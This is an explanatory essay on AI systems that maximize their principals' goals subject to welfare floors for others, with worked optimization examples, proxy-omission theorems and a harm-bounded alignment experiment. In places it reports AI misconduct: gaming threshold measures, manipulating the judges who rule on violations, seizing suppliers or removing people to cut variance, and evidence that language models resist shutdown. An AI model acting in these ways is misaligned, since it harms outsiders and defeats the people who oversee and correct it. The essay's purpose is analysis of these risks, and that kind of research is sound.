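# When a guaranteed minimum becomes all that others get: AI that serves its principals subject to a welfare floor

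## The argument: what a minimum for others does when the goal belongs to someone else

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare, income or treatment that a plan must give each person the floor protects. Minimum-wage laws and human-rights treaties set floors, and some researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI). People build or hire nearly all AI systems to get something done, but the systems' actions also affect people who gave them no instructions, such as tenants whose landlord uses AI to set the rent or drivers whose delivery firm uses AI to assign work. A floor lets a system serve whoever runs it, as long as nobody else ends up too badly off.

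A principal is a person or body whose objectives an AI is designed or instructed to advance. A non-principal is anyone else the AI affects. An optimizer is any system that searches for the best plan, and its objective is the quantity it tries to maximize.

Suppose an AI maximizes its principals' objective subject to a welfare floor for everyone else, and that raising the others above the floor would leave the principals worse off. The best plan then leaves the others exactly at the floor, even if no one bears them ill will. The minimum determines what they get because nothing else in the problem gives the AI a reason to give them more.

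The argument rests on four premises. First, the objective counts only what happens to the principals, so a gain to anyone else adds nothing to it. Second, the floor is the only rule that protects everyone else. Third, resources are scarce, so the principals could have used any unit of money, land or computing time that goes to a non-principal. Fourth, the AI is good at its task, since a poor optimizer would leave surpluses that a better one would collect. If any of these premises is false, the conclusion can fail.

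### Proposals built this way

The first premise describes a common way of thinking about AI. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, split AI alignment in two. An AI has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals fit the broader goals of society and take account of everyone it affects. The difference between the two is externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. One of their examples shows direct alignment without social alignment. A developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, finds out that it sharply increases political polarization, and changes nothing.

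Full social alignment would need a ranking of every outcome that society might have to choose between. Korinek and Balwit think nobody can supply one, partly because people disagree and partly because of Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no general method short of dictatorship turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social one. Society can still supply a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. Societies often write such a ranking down as rights, and legislators can also mandate minimum standards. Korinek and Balwit suggest nearly everyone might agree that nobody should develop an AI that displaces all human labour without making sure people have the material resources to survive.

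So defensible reasoning can lead to a floor. People agree most easily about the worst outcomes, so the rules cover those and leave the rest, which can be a great deal, to the operator. On Korinek and Balwit's account, a corporation's AI can heavily damage a competitor and still count as aligned with society, because society's norms permit competition.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, put the arrangement into a formula. For an AI that serves the public, he averages the values of every human with equal weight, after a transformation that makes gains to the least satisfied count for more. For a private AI he replaces this with

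u = Σ c(d) · u_d, summed over the owners only,

where u_d is how highly owner d values an outcome and the weights c(d) add up to 1. The weights might follow the number of shares each owner holds. In the extreme case there is one owner with a weight of 1, and everybody else on Earth has a weight of zero.

To protect people outside the sum, Hibbard suggested that the AI could calculate how each human would value the results of an action, and its designers could prohibit actions that cause "too great a reduction" for anyone. This floor is relative, since it permits a limited loss from where each person already stands. An optimizer would use up the permitted loss wherever doing so brought the owners any gain. Read literally, the rule also tests one action at a time, so it could allow a series of small reductions that add up to one it would prohibit. Hibbard mentions ethical rules and objective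 measures of physical and mental health as alternatives, but he is not confident in those either. Rules can be ambiguous, measures would have to change as humans change, and constraints may be hard to enforce on several competing AI systems at once.

The most developed proposal is *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), by Bajgar, an AI researcher, and Horenovsky, a legal scholar. They want every AI system to respect a core of negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. These rights would limit how a system may pursue its main goal, which they assume would be to produce value for its owner. In their example, a household robot has the goal of keeping a house clean but may not harm anyone who comes in or damage their belongings. Without such constraints, the robot could meet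 its goal by getting rid of the inhabitants. A system of courts and commissions would decide what counts as a violation. *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), a short statement of the same proposal on Verfassungsblog, describes how the AI would learn to predict those decisions and avoid any plan likely to be judged a violation.

A floor made of negative rights requires less than a floor on income. Bajgar and Horenovsky see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions, so a person who has little before the AI arrives may still have little afterwards. They warn that relying too heavily on their proposal could produce a technological environment "stretched to the limits of what human rights protections allow", with much value lost compared to what the technology could have brought. This warning is close to the claim about floors, although Bajgar and Horenovsky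 favour a floor and describe the outcome as a risk. They regard rights as a partial solution and expect other work to supply the positive goals.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of a resource among one principal and nine non-principals, with a floor of 5 units each. For simplicity, each person's welfare equals the number of units they hold.

The AI gives each of the nine non-principals 5 units, 45 in total, and gives the principal the remaining 55. No plan does better, because if a plan gave some non-principal 6 units, moving the sixth unit to the principal would raise the objective and still leave that person at the floor. The same is true of any surplus above 5, however small, so the best plan gives all nine exactly 5.

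If the total grows to 1,000, perhaps because the AI has made production ten times as efficient, the nine floors still add up to 45 units. The principal gets 955 and each of the others still gets 5, so their joint share falls from 45% to 4.5%.

| Total | Floor | Principal gets | Each of the nine gets | Joint share of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 6 | 46 | 6 | 54% |
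| 1,000 | 5 | 955 | 5 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 946 | 6 | 5.4% |

In economics and engineering, a constraint is called binding if the best plan meets it exactly and would change if the constraint moved. All nine floors are binding. Slack is the amount by which a plan exceeds what a constraint requires, and it is zero for all nine. The shadow price of a floor is how much the objective would lose if the floor rose by one unit. Raising one person's floor from 5 to 6 would leave the principal with 1 unit less, and raising all nine would leave the principal with 9 less.

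In symbols, call the total T, the floor f, the principal's amount x₀ and the others' amounts x₁ to x₉. The AI maximizes x₀ subject to

x₀ + x₁ + … + x₉ ≤ T, and xᵢ ≥ f for each of the nine.

The solution is xᵢ = f and x₀ = T − 9f, which holds as long as T is at least 9f. Raising f by 1 reduces the principal's share by 9. Any increase in T goes entirely to the principal, including all 900 extra units when T grows from 100 to 1,000. With 100 units, no plan can meet a floor above about 11.1 for all nine others.

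Slack and shadow price are tied together by a result called complementary slackness. In the notation of Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, each constraint has a multiplier λ, which is its shadow price, and at the best plan the multiplier times the slack equals zero. For the floors this reads

λᵢ · (xᵢ − f) = 0.

At least one of the two factors must therefore be zero. If a floor makes the principal worse off, the person it protects gets exactly what the floor requires. Raising the floor slightly for someone who already has more than it requires would change nothing, so its price is zero. This result needs a technical condition that usually holds in convex problems and holds in this one.

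An older example shows how someone can end up above a minimum without anyone intending it. *Linear Programming Notes VI* uses the diet problem, in which a cafeteria looks for the cheapest combination of foods that supplies every required nutrient. If a nutrient has a positive shadow price, meaning that requiring more of it would raise the cost, the cheapest diet contains exactly the required amount. Suppose that every food contains as much vitamin E as vitamin C, but people need only half as much E. A cafeteria that buys just enough vitamin C then supplies twice the necessary vitamin E, so it would pay nothing for an extra vitamin E pill. Some non-principals get more than their minimum in the same way. If a brewery needs very clean water and a village drinks from the same river, the village may get water well above the legal standard, at no extra cost to the brewery.

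As the total grows, the shadow price becomes a smaller share of what the principal has. At a total of 100, one more unit for each of the nine takes 9 of the principal's 55 units, about 16%. At a total of 1,000, it takes 9 of 955, which is under 1%. A person with 955 units might well give away 9, but the AI in the example will not unless its objective includes the principal's wish to be generous. Without that, the objective counts the 9 units as a loss and counts no benefit from giving them.

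The result depends on the objective. Korinek and Balwit describe a welfare function that adds up everyone's consumption, which makes every division of the 100 units equally good. They also describe one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that depends only on how the worst-off person fares, which gives all ten people 10 units each. The result also depends on fixing the floor in units. A floor of 5% of the total would have given each of the nine 50 units out of 1,000. The arithmetic does not show that the nine have a complaint. On the sufficientarian view, justice requires that everyone have enough, and inequality above that level matters less or not at all, so 5 units may be all that anyone owes them.

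The example also assumes that the AI knows exactly what each person will end up with, but real plans have uncertain results. If deliveries can fall short by up to 1 unit, the AI has to aim for 6 to make sure it never breaches the floor, and the principal gets 46.

Bajgar and Horenovsky give a way to weigh such risks. The AI would estimate the chance that a plan violates a right, drop the plan if the chance exceeds a very low threshold, and subtract a penalty from the plan's reward for any risk below it. They set the penalty for a violation at R/p, where R is the most reward the task can bring and p can be read as the highest tolerable chance of a violation. If R is 100 and p is 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a 1-in-500 chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 200, which is more than the task's maximum reward. A plan with a 1-in-100,000 chance has an expected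 penalty of 1, so the AI goes ahead with it if it brings more than 1 in extra reward.

Caution of this kind gives people a margin above the floor, but that margin is only as wide as the AI's uncertainty, so it narrows as the AI gets better at predicting.

### Goodhart's law and threshold measures

So far the floor has applied to welfare itself, but a real rule has to set the floor on something an inspector or a computer can check, such as income or a test score. This creates a second problem. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody uses it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for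 AI* (2020) summarizes.

All four could affect a floor on income. Income and well-being are only loosely correlated, so some people above the floor will be doing badly (regressional Goodhart). The correlation may also hold only under ordinary conditions, and in an economy that an AI has reorganized around its principal, the same income might buy much less food (extremal). If income went with well-being because both came from steady work, cash alone will not provide the other benefits of work (causal). And whoever pays for the floor has a reason to look for cheaper payments that still count as income (adversarial). *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats the extremal kind as especially worrying because a measure can look sound under weak optimization and then fail under strong optimization with little or no warning, so good results from a weaker system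 are poor evidence about a stronger one.

How much harm follows depends on how large the gap between measure and goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Intuitively, a hard search for high scores finds both good plans and plans that the measure badly overrates. If enormous overratings are common enough, the overrated plans displace the good ones among the highest scorers. Their proof assumes that the goal and the gap are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence does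 not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. For a heavy-tailed gap, they construct an example in which over-optimization occurs.

These theorems concern an optimizer that drives a measure as high as it will go. Under a floor, the optimizer instead has to raise the measure to a given level with as little loss to the principal as possible. A threshold measure records only whether someone has reached a level, or how many people have, so anything beyond that doesn't count. The best plan gets the measure to register that the level has been reached in whatever way takes the least from the principal, which may do little for the person concerned.

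In the 100-unit example, suppose the measure reads 5 whenever a person receives goods that are really worth 3. The AI then spends 27 units on the nine, and the principal gets 73 instead of 55. Each unit by which the measure overstates the holdings of all nine is worth 9 to the principal, which is also the shadow price. So when a floor takes a lot from the principal, the principal also has a lot to gain if the AI cheats the measure. A rule that counts heads creates another problem. If it asks only that eight of the nine hold at least 5 units, the best plan for the principal gives eight people 5 and the ninth nothing, and the principal gets 60. Optimization can sacrifice whatever a measure leaves out, just as it can sacrifice whatever an objective leaves out. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalized this danger by showing that such omissions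 can be catastrophic when resources are used optimally.

Court rulings are threshold measures too. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that a court ultimately declares conduct either legal or illegal, and they count this as an advantage because it gives a machine-learning system something definite to predict. It also lets the system do just enough to stay legal. They discuss the problem AI researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an AI whose best plan is ruled out by a constraint may settle on the closest plan that respects the letter of the constraint but violates its spirit. An AI might even influence the judges so that they approve whatever it does. They suggest protecting general values instead of narrow rules, training the system on its task and its penalties together, and letting later judges increase a penalty when new harms come to light. They still list manipulation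 of the judges among the main open challenges for their proposal.

### When the floor would not bind

The claim is conditional, and there are at least five situations in which non-principals would get more than the minimum, or could:

- The objective also values the others, because the principals care about them or because the designers gave weights to everyone; where a unit is worth the same to whoever holds it, as in the example, the others' weight would have to exceed the principal's before the best plan moved a single unit, but a much smaller weight is enough if extra units matter less to a person who already has many.
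- Helping the others helps the principals, as when better-fed workers produce more, and the AI then spends on them up to the point where the last unit spent brings back exactly one unit.
- The principals want nothing more, so that a principal with a use for only 40 of the 55 units leaves 15 over, though nothing in the objective then decides whether the others receive them.
- The AI lacks information about how much each person already has or what the cheapest acceptable plan would be, and it overpays.
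- A breach carries a heavy penalty and the AI cannot control results exactly, which makes it worthwhile to aim somewhat above the floor.

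## A model in which whatever the goal omits falls to its lowest allowed level

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome can be very bad for them, as it was for King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then had nothing to eat.

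In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which the outcome Russell described as happening "often" always happens. The 100-unit example is a special case of their model.

### The model and its first theorem

In the model, a human uses a robot to improve the world. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the human cares about. Raising any attribute uses up resources, which are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and the function C rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

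The human's true utility U depends on all L attributes, but the human cannot write them all down, so the robot gets a proxy objective that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, staying within the limits, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof takes five steps:

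1. Suppose the process settles on a state in which some omitted attribute k is above its bound.
2. Lower k slightly, without going below the bound. The proxy does not mention k, so its value stays the same.
3. C rises with every attribute, so lowering k frees some of the resource.
4. C has no sudden jumps, so the robot can use what it has freed to raise some attribute j that the proxy does mention, by a small amount, and still respect the limit.
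5. The proxy rises with j, so the new state scores higher. The original state was not the best one available, and a process that ends at the best state cannot have settled there.

This argument doesn't need the convexity that results about shadow prices usually rely on. It also never uses U, so it holds whether or not the human cares about the omitted attributes. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out that the attributes could be the well-being of different people. If the omitted ones are the welfare of non-principals, their lower bounds are welfare floors, and Theorem 1 means that the best plan leaves every non-principal exactly at the floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also gives each person a floor, and there too only the binding floors change what the AI aims for.

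The argument depends heavily on the assumption that C rises with every attribute. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that readers could easily miss how important this assumption is. It rules out cases like the village downstream from the brewery, where step 3 fails and people may stay above the floor.

### A recommendation system with floors

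Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only A + B.

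The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. The system instead puts everything into A and B. If C and D can fall to 0, A and B reach about 7.07 each and the total is only 14.1. Adding a floor under C and D changes the result as follows:

| Floor under C and D | A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
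| 3 | 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |

C and D are at the floor in every row. A floor of 3 recovers most of the lost value. A floor of 5 happens to recover all of it, but choosing 5 requires knowing the best state in advance. A floor of 6 is too high, and the total falls again.

The system pushes others down to the floor even when the gain is tiny. When the floor drops from 1 to 0, the system takes one unit each from C and D, though this adds only about 0.14 to the objective.

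In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the designers want all four attributes, so the result disappoints them. The same table could also describe a company that wants only A and B, with C and D being the welfare of two groups of outsiders. The company then does best with a floor of 0, and every higher floor leaves it worse off. A low total is a failure only to someone who also counts the outsiders' welfare.

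Including the outsiders in the objective may not be enough to raise them above the floor. If the system maximizes A + B + 0.1(C + D), C and D would each come to about 0.7 without a floor, so a floor of 3 would still bind. It stops binding only when the weight on C and D reaches about 0.47. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives like this, which count everything people care about but trade the parts off at the wrong rates. They prove that some such objective leads to the worst point on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In their example, a restaurant's AI values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Their theorem does not show how likely training is to produce such an objective.

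### How bad the final state can be

Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it may even be the best. Their Theorem 2 covers the cases in which it must be bad. It applies when, for every level of true utility u, the states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least u form a compact set. Here that means the set is closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or brings true utility below u.

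According to Theorem 2, this condition holds if and only if setting the floor under any one omitted attribute low enough can make the result arbitrarily bad. More exactly, for every utility level u, every proxy that leaves something out, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that true utility ends at or below u whenever the floor under k is below B.

The proof that compactness leads to harm reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. Because the set is compact, it contains a state that scores highest on the proxy, and k has a minimum value within it. If the floor under k is lower than that minimum, the robot can start from the highest-scoring state, lower k a little and raise something the proxy mentions. The proxy's overall maximum must therefore lie outside the set, among the states worth less than u.

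Neth gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximizes happiness alone, with a floor of 0 under beauty, ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If the floor were −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and the total would fall to about −5.7. Lowering the floor further can make the total arbitrarily low while adding almost no happiness.

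The recommendation example cannot get this bad, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. Its resource limit uses squares, and squares of negative numbers are positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Even with a floor of −50, C and D would stop at 0 and the total would stay at 14.1.

### Floors high enough to prevent a loss

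The first of Neth's two objections to Theorem 2 is that it applies only when floors are low enough, and real ones might not be. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4, maximizing happiness raises the total to 4.25. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us" here, because the robot would keep trading beauty for happiness if beauty could fall any further.

The other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If utility cannot fall below −100, then every state that respects the resource limit has a utility of at least −100. The set of these states is unbounded, because the resource limit lets attributes fall indefinitely, so it is not compact. Yet it is reasonable to think there is a limit to how bad things can get, and optimizing a proxy can still do harm when there is one.

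Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. By Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes end up at their floors, so the robot never reaches the best state when Minimal Balance holds. The recommendation example satisfies the condition with a floor of 3, because the best state has 5 of everything. With a floor of 5, the condition fails and the system reaches the best state.

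To explain why Minimal Balance is plausible, Neth asks readers to imagine the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. True utility stands for the best agreement among all of them, and the proxy stands for the best agreement among only those who are represented. Minimal Balance is then the claim that a good agreement would give something to at least one person who has no representative. Neth offers this as a heuristic, but it is almost a literal description when the attributes are people's welfare. A sufficientarian who thinks that 3 units are enough, and that nothing above 3 matters, could regard a state with every outsider at 3 as one of the best, and would then reject Minimal Balance.

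Few plans reach the best state, so missing it is a minor fault. Actual Balance is a condition under which optimizing the proxy must leave things worse than they were. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state.

Whether Actual Balance holds can depend on the floor. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a total of 6. If the floor under beauty is below 2, the condition holds and the total ends below 6. If the floor is exactly 2, happiness rises to 4, beauty falls to 2, and the total stays at 6. If the floor is between 2 and 3, the total ends above 6. But if x and y are the welfare of two people, the second person has still lost up to a third of what they had, even when the total has not fallen.

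Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be. It guarantees harm where it holds, but harm can occur without it. Suppose the recommendation system starts with 2 each of A and B and 6 each of C and D, for a total of 16. With a floor of 0, the system reduces the total to 14.1. Yet Actual Balance does not hold, because a state with no diversity and about 5.8 of each of the other three attributes would total 17.3.

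Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is how far the state the robot reaches falls short of the best possible state, and actual proxy loss is how far it falls short of the present state. From that starting point of 16, a floor of 0 gives an ideal loss of 5.9 and an actual loss of 1.9. With a floor of 3, the ideal loss shrinks to 1.2 and the actual loss becomes a gain of 2.8.

### Three remedies

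Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, so any rise in the proxy is also a rise in true utility. In the recommendation example, C and D would stay at 6 and the total would rise from 16 to 19.5. This amounts to setting both a floor and a ceiling at each omitted person's present level. They lose nothing, but they also get no share of what the AI produces.

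Holding things constant can itself be harmful. Another NeurIPS referee gave the example of a growing tree. If the objective doesn't include the tree's height, the robot would have to keep cutting it. An AI that held someone's income constant would have to stop it from rising. A pure floor avoids this problem because it allows increases. Neth adds that nobody can hold an attribute constant unless they can measure it, and attributes are often left out because they are hard to measure.

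Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next check. In the worst case, the human's best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it can turn into gains for the proxy, and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the human checks.

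The human then builds each proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is roughly how much true utility would rise if that attribute got a little more of the resource. At the starting point of 16, a little more of the resource adds three times as much value in A or B as in C or D, so A + B is a good first proxy. Once all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal and the human should stop. The process converges on the best state if the robot also holds everything outside the current proxy constant and the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes.

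Neth objects that this assumes abilities that proxies were meant to make unnecessary. The human must be able to measure any attribute that might enter the proxy, and must know true utility well enough to calculate sensitivities. The referee who described the tree argued similarly that anyone who knew the true utility function could give it to the robot.

In Neth's own suggestion, called chill optimization, the human picks the best proxy available, lets the robot work, stops it when things start getting worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The human needs to know only whether true utility is going up or down. Even that can be difficult to tell, because harm may take time to appear and may have other causes, such as a natural disaster or an adversary. The robot must also let people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear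 how much of this is role-play.

A related approach limits how hard the AI optimizes from the outset, such as by stopping its training early or keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier version. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that even a proxy containing very little information about what its designer wants can improve on the designer's starting point, given the right amount of pressure to maximize it. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist, but not how to find them.

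All of these remedies suit a human who wants the total to be high. When the omitted attributes are other people's welfare, the person who controls the system may want something else. The company's objective rises from 4 to 10 as the total rises from 16 to its peak of 20, and then reaches 14.1 as the total falls to 14.1. The company has no reason to stop at the peak, or to replace a proxy that describes exactly what it wants. Someone else, such as a regulator, would need the power to stop the system or change its objective.

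### What the model leaves out

The model does not include uncertainty. Neth sketches adding it by treating each attribute as an expected value, the average of its possible levels weighted by their probabilities. A floor on expected welfare would protect people less than it seems to, since someone could fall far below the floor in bad outcomes as long as good outcomes kept the average high enough.

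Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to control its surroundings. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post, examines Russell's remark on an AI that only has to keep production at an ordinary level. The post argues that even this AI might have a use for extreme measures, because random events would keep moving production away from its target, and it could reduce these swings by building excess capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who got in its way. A welfare floor could create a similar incentive. An AI that is unsure whether someone will stay above the floor can leave a margin, but it can also make that person's life more predictable, which may leave more for the principal.

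The model also leaves out strategy, because the robot lowers attributes rather than dealing with people. People can refuse to cooperate, go to court or leave. If their cooperation is worth something to the principal, they may be able to get more than the floor.

The theorems describe where the process ends but not how long it takes. Neth notes that predicting its speed would require further assumptions about how the robot moves from one state to the next. With a slow or weak optimizer, people could stay well above their floors for years, and total welfare could rise for much of that time, as it does in the recommendation example before C and D fall below 5.

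## Welfare floors for 2,387 people in an alignment experiment

In the recommendation example, the system maintained C and D's welfare only because a floor required it. An AI can also maximize everyone's total welfare, with floors for people who would otherwise lose out. Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia tried this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, using data on which chatbot answers 2,387 people preferred. Few of those people ended up at their floors.

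### The impact vector

In the model, an AI repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two answers to the same question, on behalf of many people. Each option has measurable features, and each person has a preference vector θ, a list of numbers for how much they value each feature. An option's worth to a person is the sum of the amounts of its features, each multiplied by how much that person values the feature.

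Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the AI with one that chooses by tossing a coin. The impact vector ψ lists how much more of each feature the AI delivers, on average, than the coin would. Suppose answers differ only in warmth and detail, and people ask two questions equally often:

- On the first question, answer 1 has 2 more units of detail than answer 2. The AI picks it 90% of the time, which is 40 points more often than a coin.
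- On the second question, answer 1 is 1 unit warmer but has 1 unit less detail. The AI picks it 30% of the time, which is 20 points less often than a coin.

The impact on detail is (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and the impact on warmth is −0.2/2 = −0.1. A person's welfare is then

U = θ · ψ,

the sum of each impact times the value that person puts on it. Someone who values warmth and detail at 1 each gets −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who values warmth at 3 and detail at −1 gets −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, and would have been better off with the coin.

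Welfare is linear in the impact vector because the values stay fixed while the amounts vary, so doubling the vector doubles every gain and loss. Welfare is not linear in the AI's own parameters, so it helps to work with impacts instead. An AI that acts like one model half the time and like another the rest of the time has the average of their impacts. The possible impacts therefore form a convex set, and finding the best one is a linear programme, like the cafeteria's diet problem.

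### A floor as an extra weight

In harm-bounded alignment, the designer gives each person n a weight wₙ and a floor bₙ. The AI maximizes Σ wₙUₙ subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for everyone. A floor of 0 means nobody may do worse than with the coin, and a negative floor permits some harm.

Theorem 4 of the paper covers any set of constraints that are linear in the impact vector, and Corollary 2 applies it to floors. If at least one possible impact meets every floor, then there are multipliers ηₙ, none of them negative, such that the best impact under the floors also maximizes

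Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ

with no floors at all. To see why, suppose the AI earns a bonus of ηₙ for each unit by which person n exceeds their floor, and pays the same for each unit of shortfall. Its objective becomes

Σ wₙUₙ + Σ ηₙ(Uₙ − bₙ) = Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ − Σ ηₙbₙ.

The last sum does not depend on what the AI does, so the bonuses amount to extra weights. Linear programming duality guarantees that some set of bonuses makes the best impact under the floors a best choice here too. By complementary slackness, ηₙ is zero for anyone above their floor, so only people exactly at their floor can get extra weight.

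The extra weights alone may not identify the right plan, because several plans can tie. In the original 100-unit example, each of the nine has a weight of 0 and a multiplier of 1, which equals the principal's weight, so every division of the 100 units scores the same. The AI still needs the floor to choose among them.

Theorem 4 also shows that each further rise in the floors lowers the total by at least as much as an equal rise before it. If one impact meets a low set of floors and another meets a high set, their average meets the floors halfway between, and its total is halfway between their totals. The best plan for the halfway floors has at least as high a total, so the second half of the rise from the low floors to the high ones must lower the total by at least as much as the first half.

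Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several ways to set the floor. Besides the coin-toss level, a designer could guarantee everyone what they would get from a random dictatorship, in which the AI picks one person at random for each question and gives that person's preferred answer. Another floor limits each person's loss to a fraction, such as 5%, of the most they could gain. The highest floor that everyone can have at once is the max-min value.

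They also describe a "public spirit" constraint, which lets a person's welfare fall further when the gain to society is larger. With the public-spirit parameter at one half, a person may lose at most as much as the weighted average gains. The guaranteed minimum therefore falls as society does better, whereas under a share rule it rises.

### What the floors did to the annotators

The data come from Community Alignment, in which over 3,000 annotators in five countries made more than 200,000 choices between chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices. They used a language model to turn each answer into numbers, reduced these to 15 interpretable features, and estimated each annotator's preference vector from their choices. They calculated the effects of several ways of combining the preferences, without retraining a chatbot.

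These included the utilitarian optimum, which maximizes total welfare with no floors, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is the standard way to train chatbots on people's judgments, and it pools those judgments regardless of who made them. The others were a random dictatorship with equal chances for all, and harm-bounded alignment at three different floors.

Under the first three methods, welfare varied widely and some annotators did worse than with the coin. The three floors cut off the bottom of the distribution by construction. As the floor rose towards zero, it bound more people and narrowed the distribution, and average welfare fell.

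Most of that loss came from a small number of people. Removing one of them from the data would also remove their floor, and everyone else would gain as the AI moved back towards the utilitarian optimum. The pattern was similar when each person could lose at most 5% of their own best possible welfare. A designer worried about such losses could use another constraint from the paper, which limits how much everyone else can lose when the AI accommodates any one person. It reduces the relative weight of people whose preferences take a lot from others to accommodate, whereas a floor raises it.

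Identifying those people is harder. The annotators made 57 choices each on average, and the linear model correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. The researchers split each annotator's choices into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much every annotator affected every other. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The floors also protect only estimated welfare, so someone whose preferences the model got wrong could be below their floor. The broad findings about welfare are more robust. When the researchers allowed for curved preferences, where more of a feature can be worth less and less, annotators' welfare levels had a correlation of 0.79 with the original ones. Ignoring the curves would reduce total welfare by about 4%.

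The random dictatorship is a useful comparison because it has no floors but still spreads influence widely. Nobody can benefit from misreporting their preferences under it. When people's choices were highly consistent, it also left the smallest differences in welfare between them across the paper's four datasets. On Community Alignment, it produced 26% less total welfare than the utilitarian optimum. The loss was larger where people disagreed more. It was 16% for choices about who should get a kidney and 42% for the Moral Machine, a survey about which people a driverless car should spare.

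### Setting the others' weights to zero

The experiment's objective includes everyone. If only a few principals had positive weights instead, then by Corollary 2 each non-principal's total weight would be 0 + ηₙ. Non-principals would have no influence on the AI unless their floors were binding, and then only enough to keep them at their floors. This is an inference from the theorem, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test it.

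Even then, many non-principals would probably end up above their floors. The same AI answers everyone's questions, so people who share the principals' tastes benefit without the principals giving anything up. The linear programme also has only 15 variables, so its best solution is normally a corner where 15 constraints meet. Barring ties, this means at most 15 of the 2,387 floors can bind at once, whatever the weights are. So although most annotators ended up above their floors, this is weak evidence that their weights protected them.

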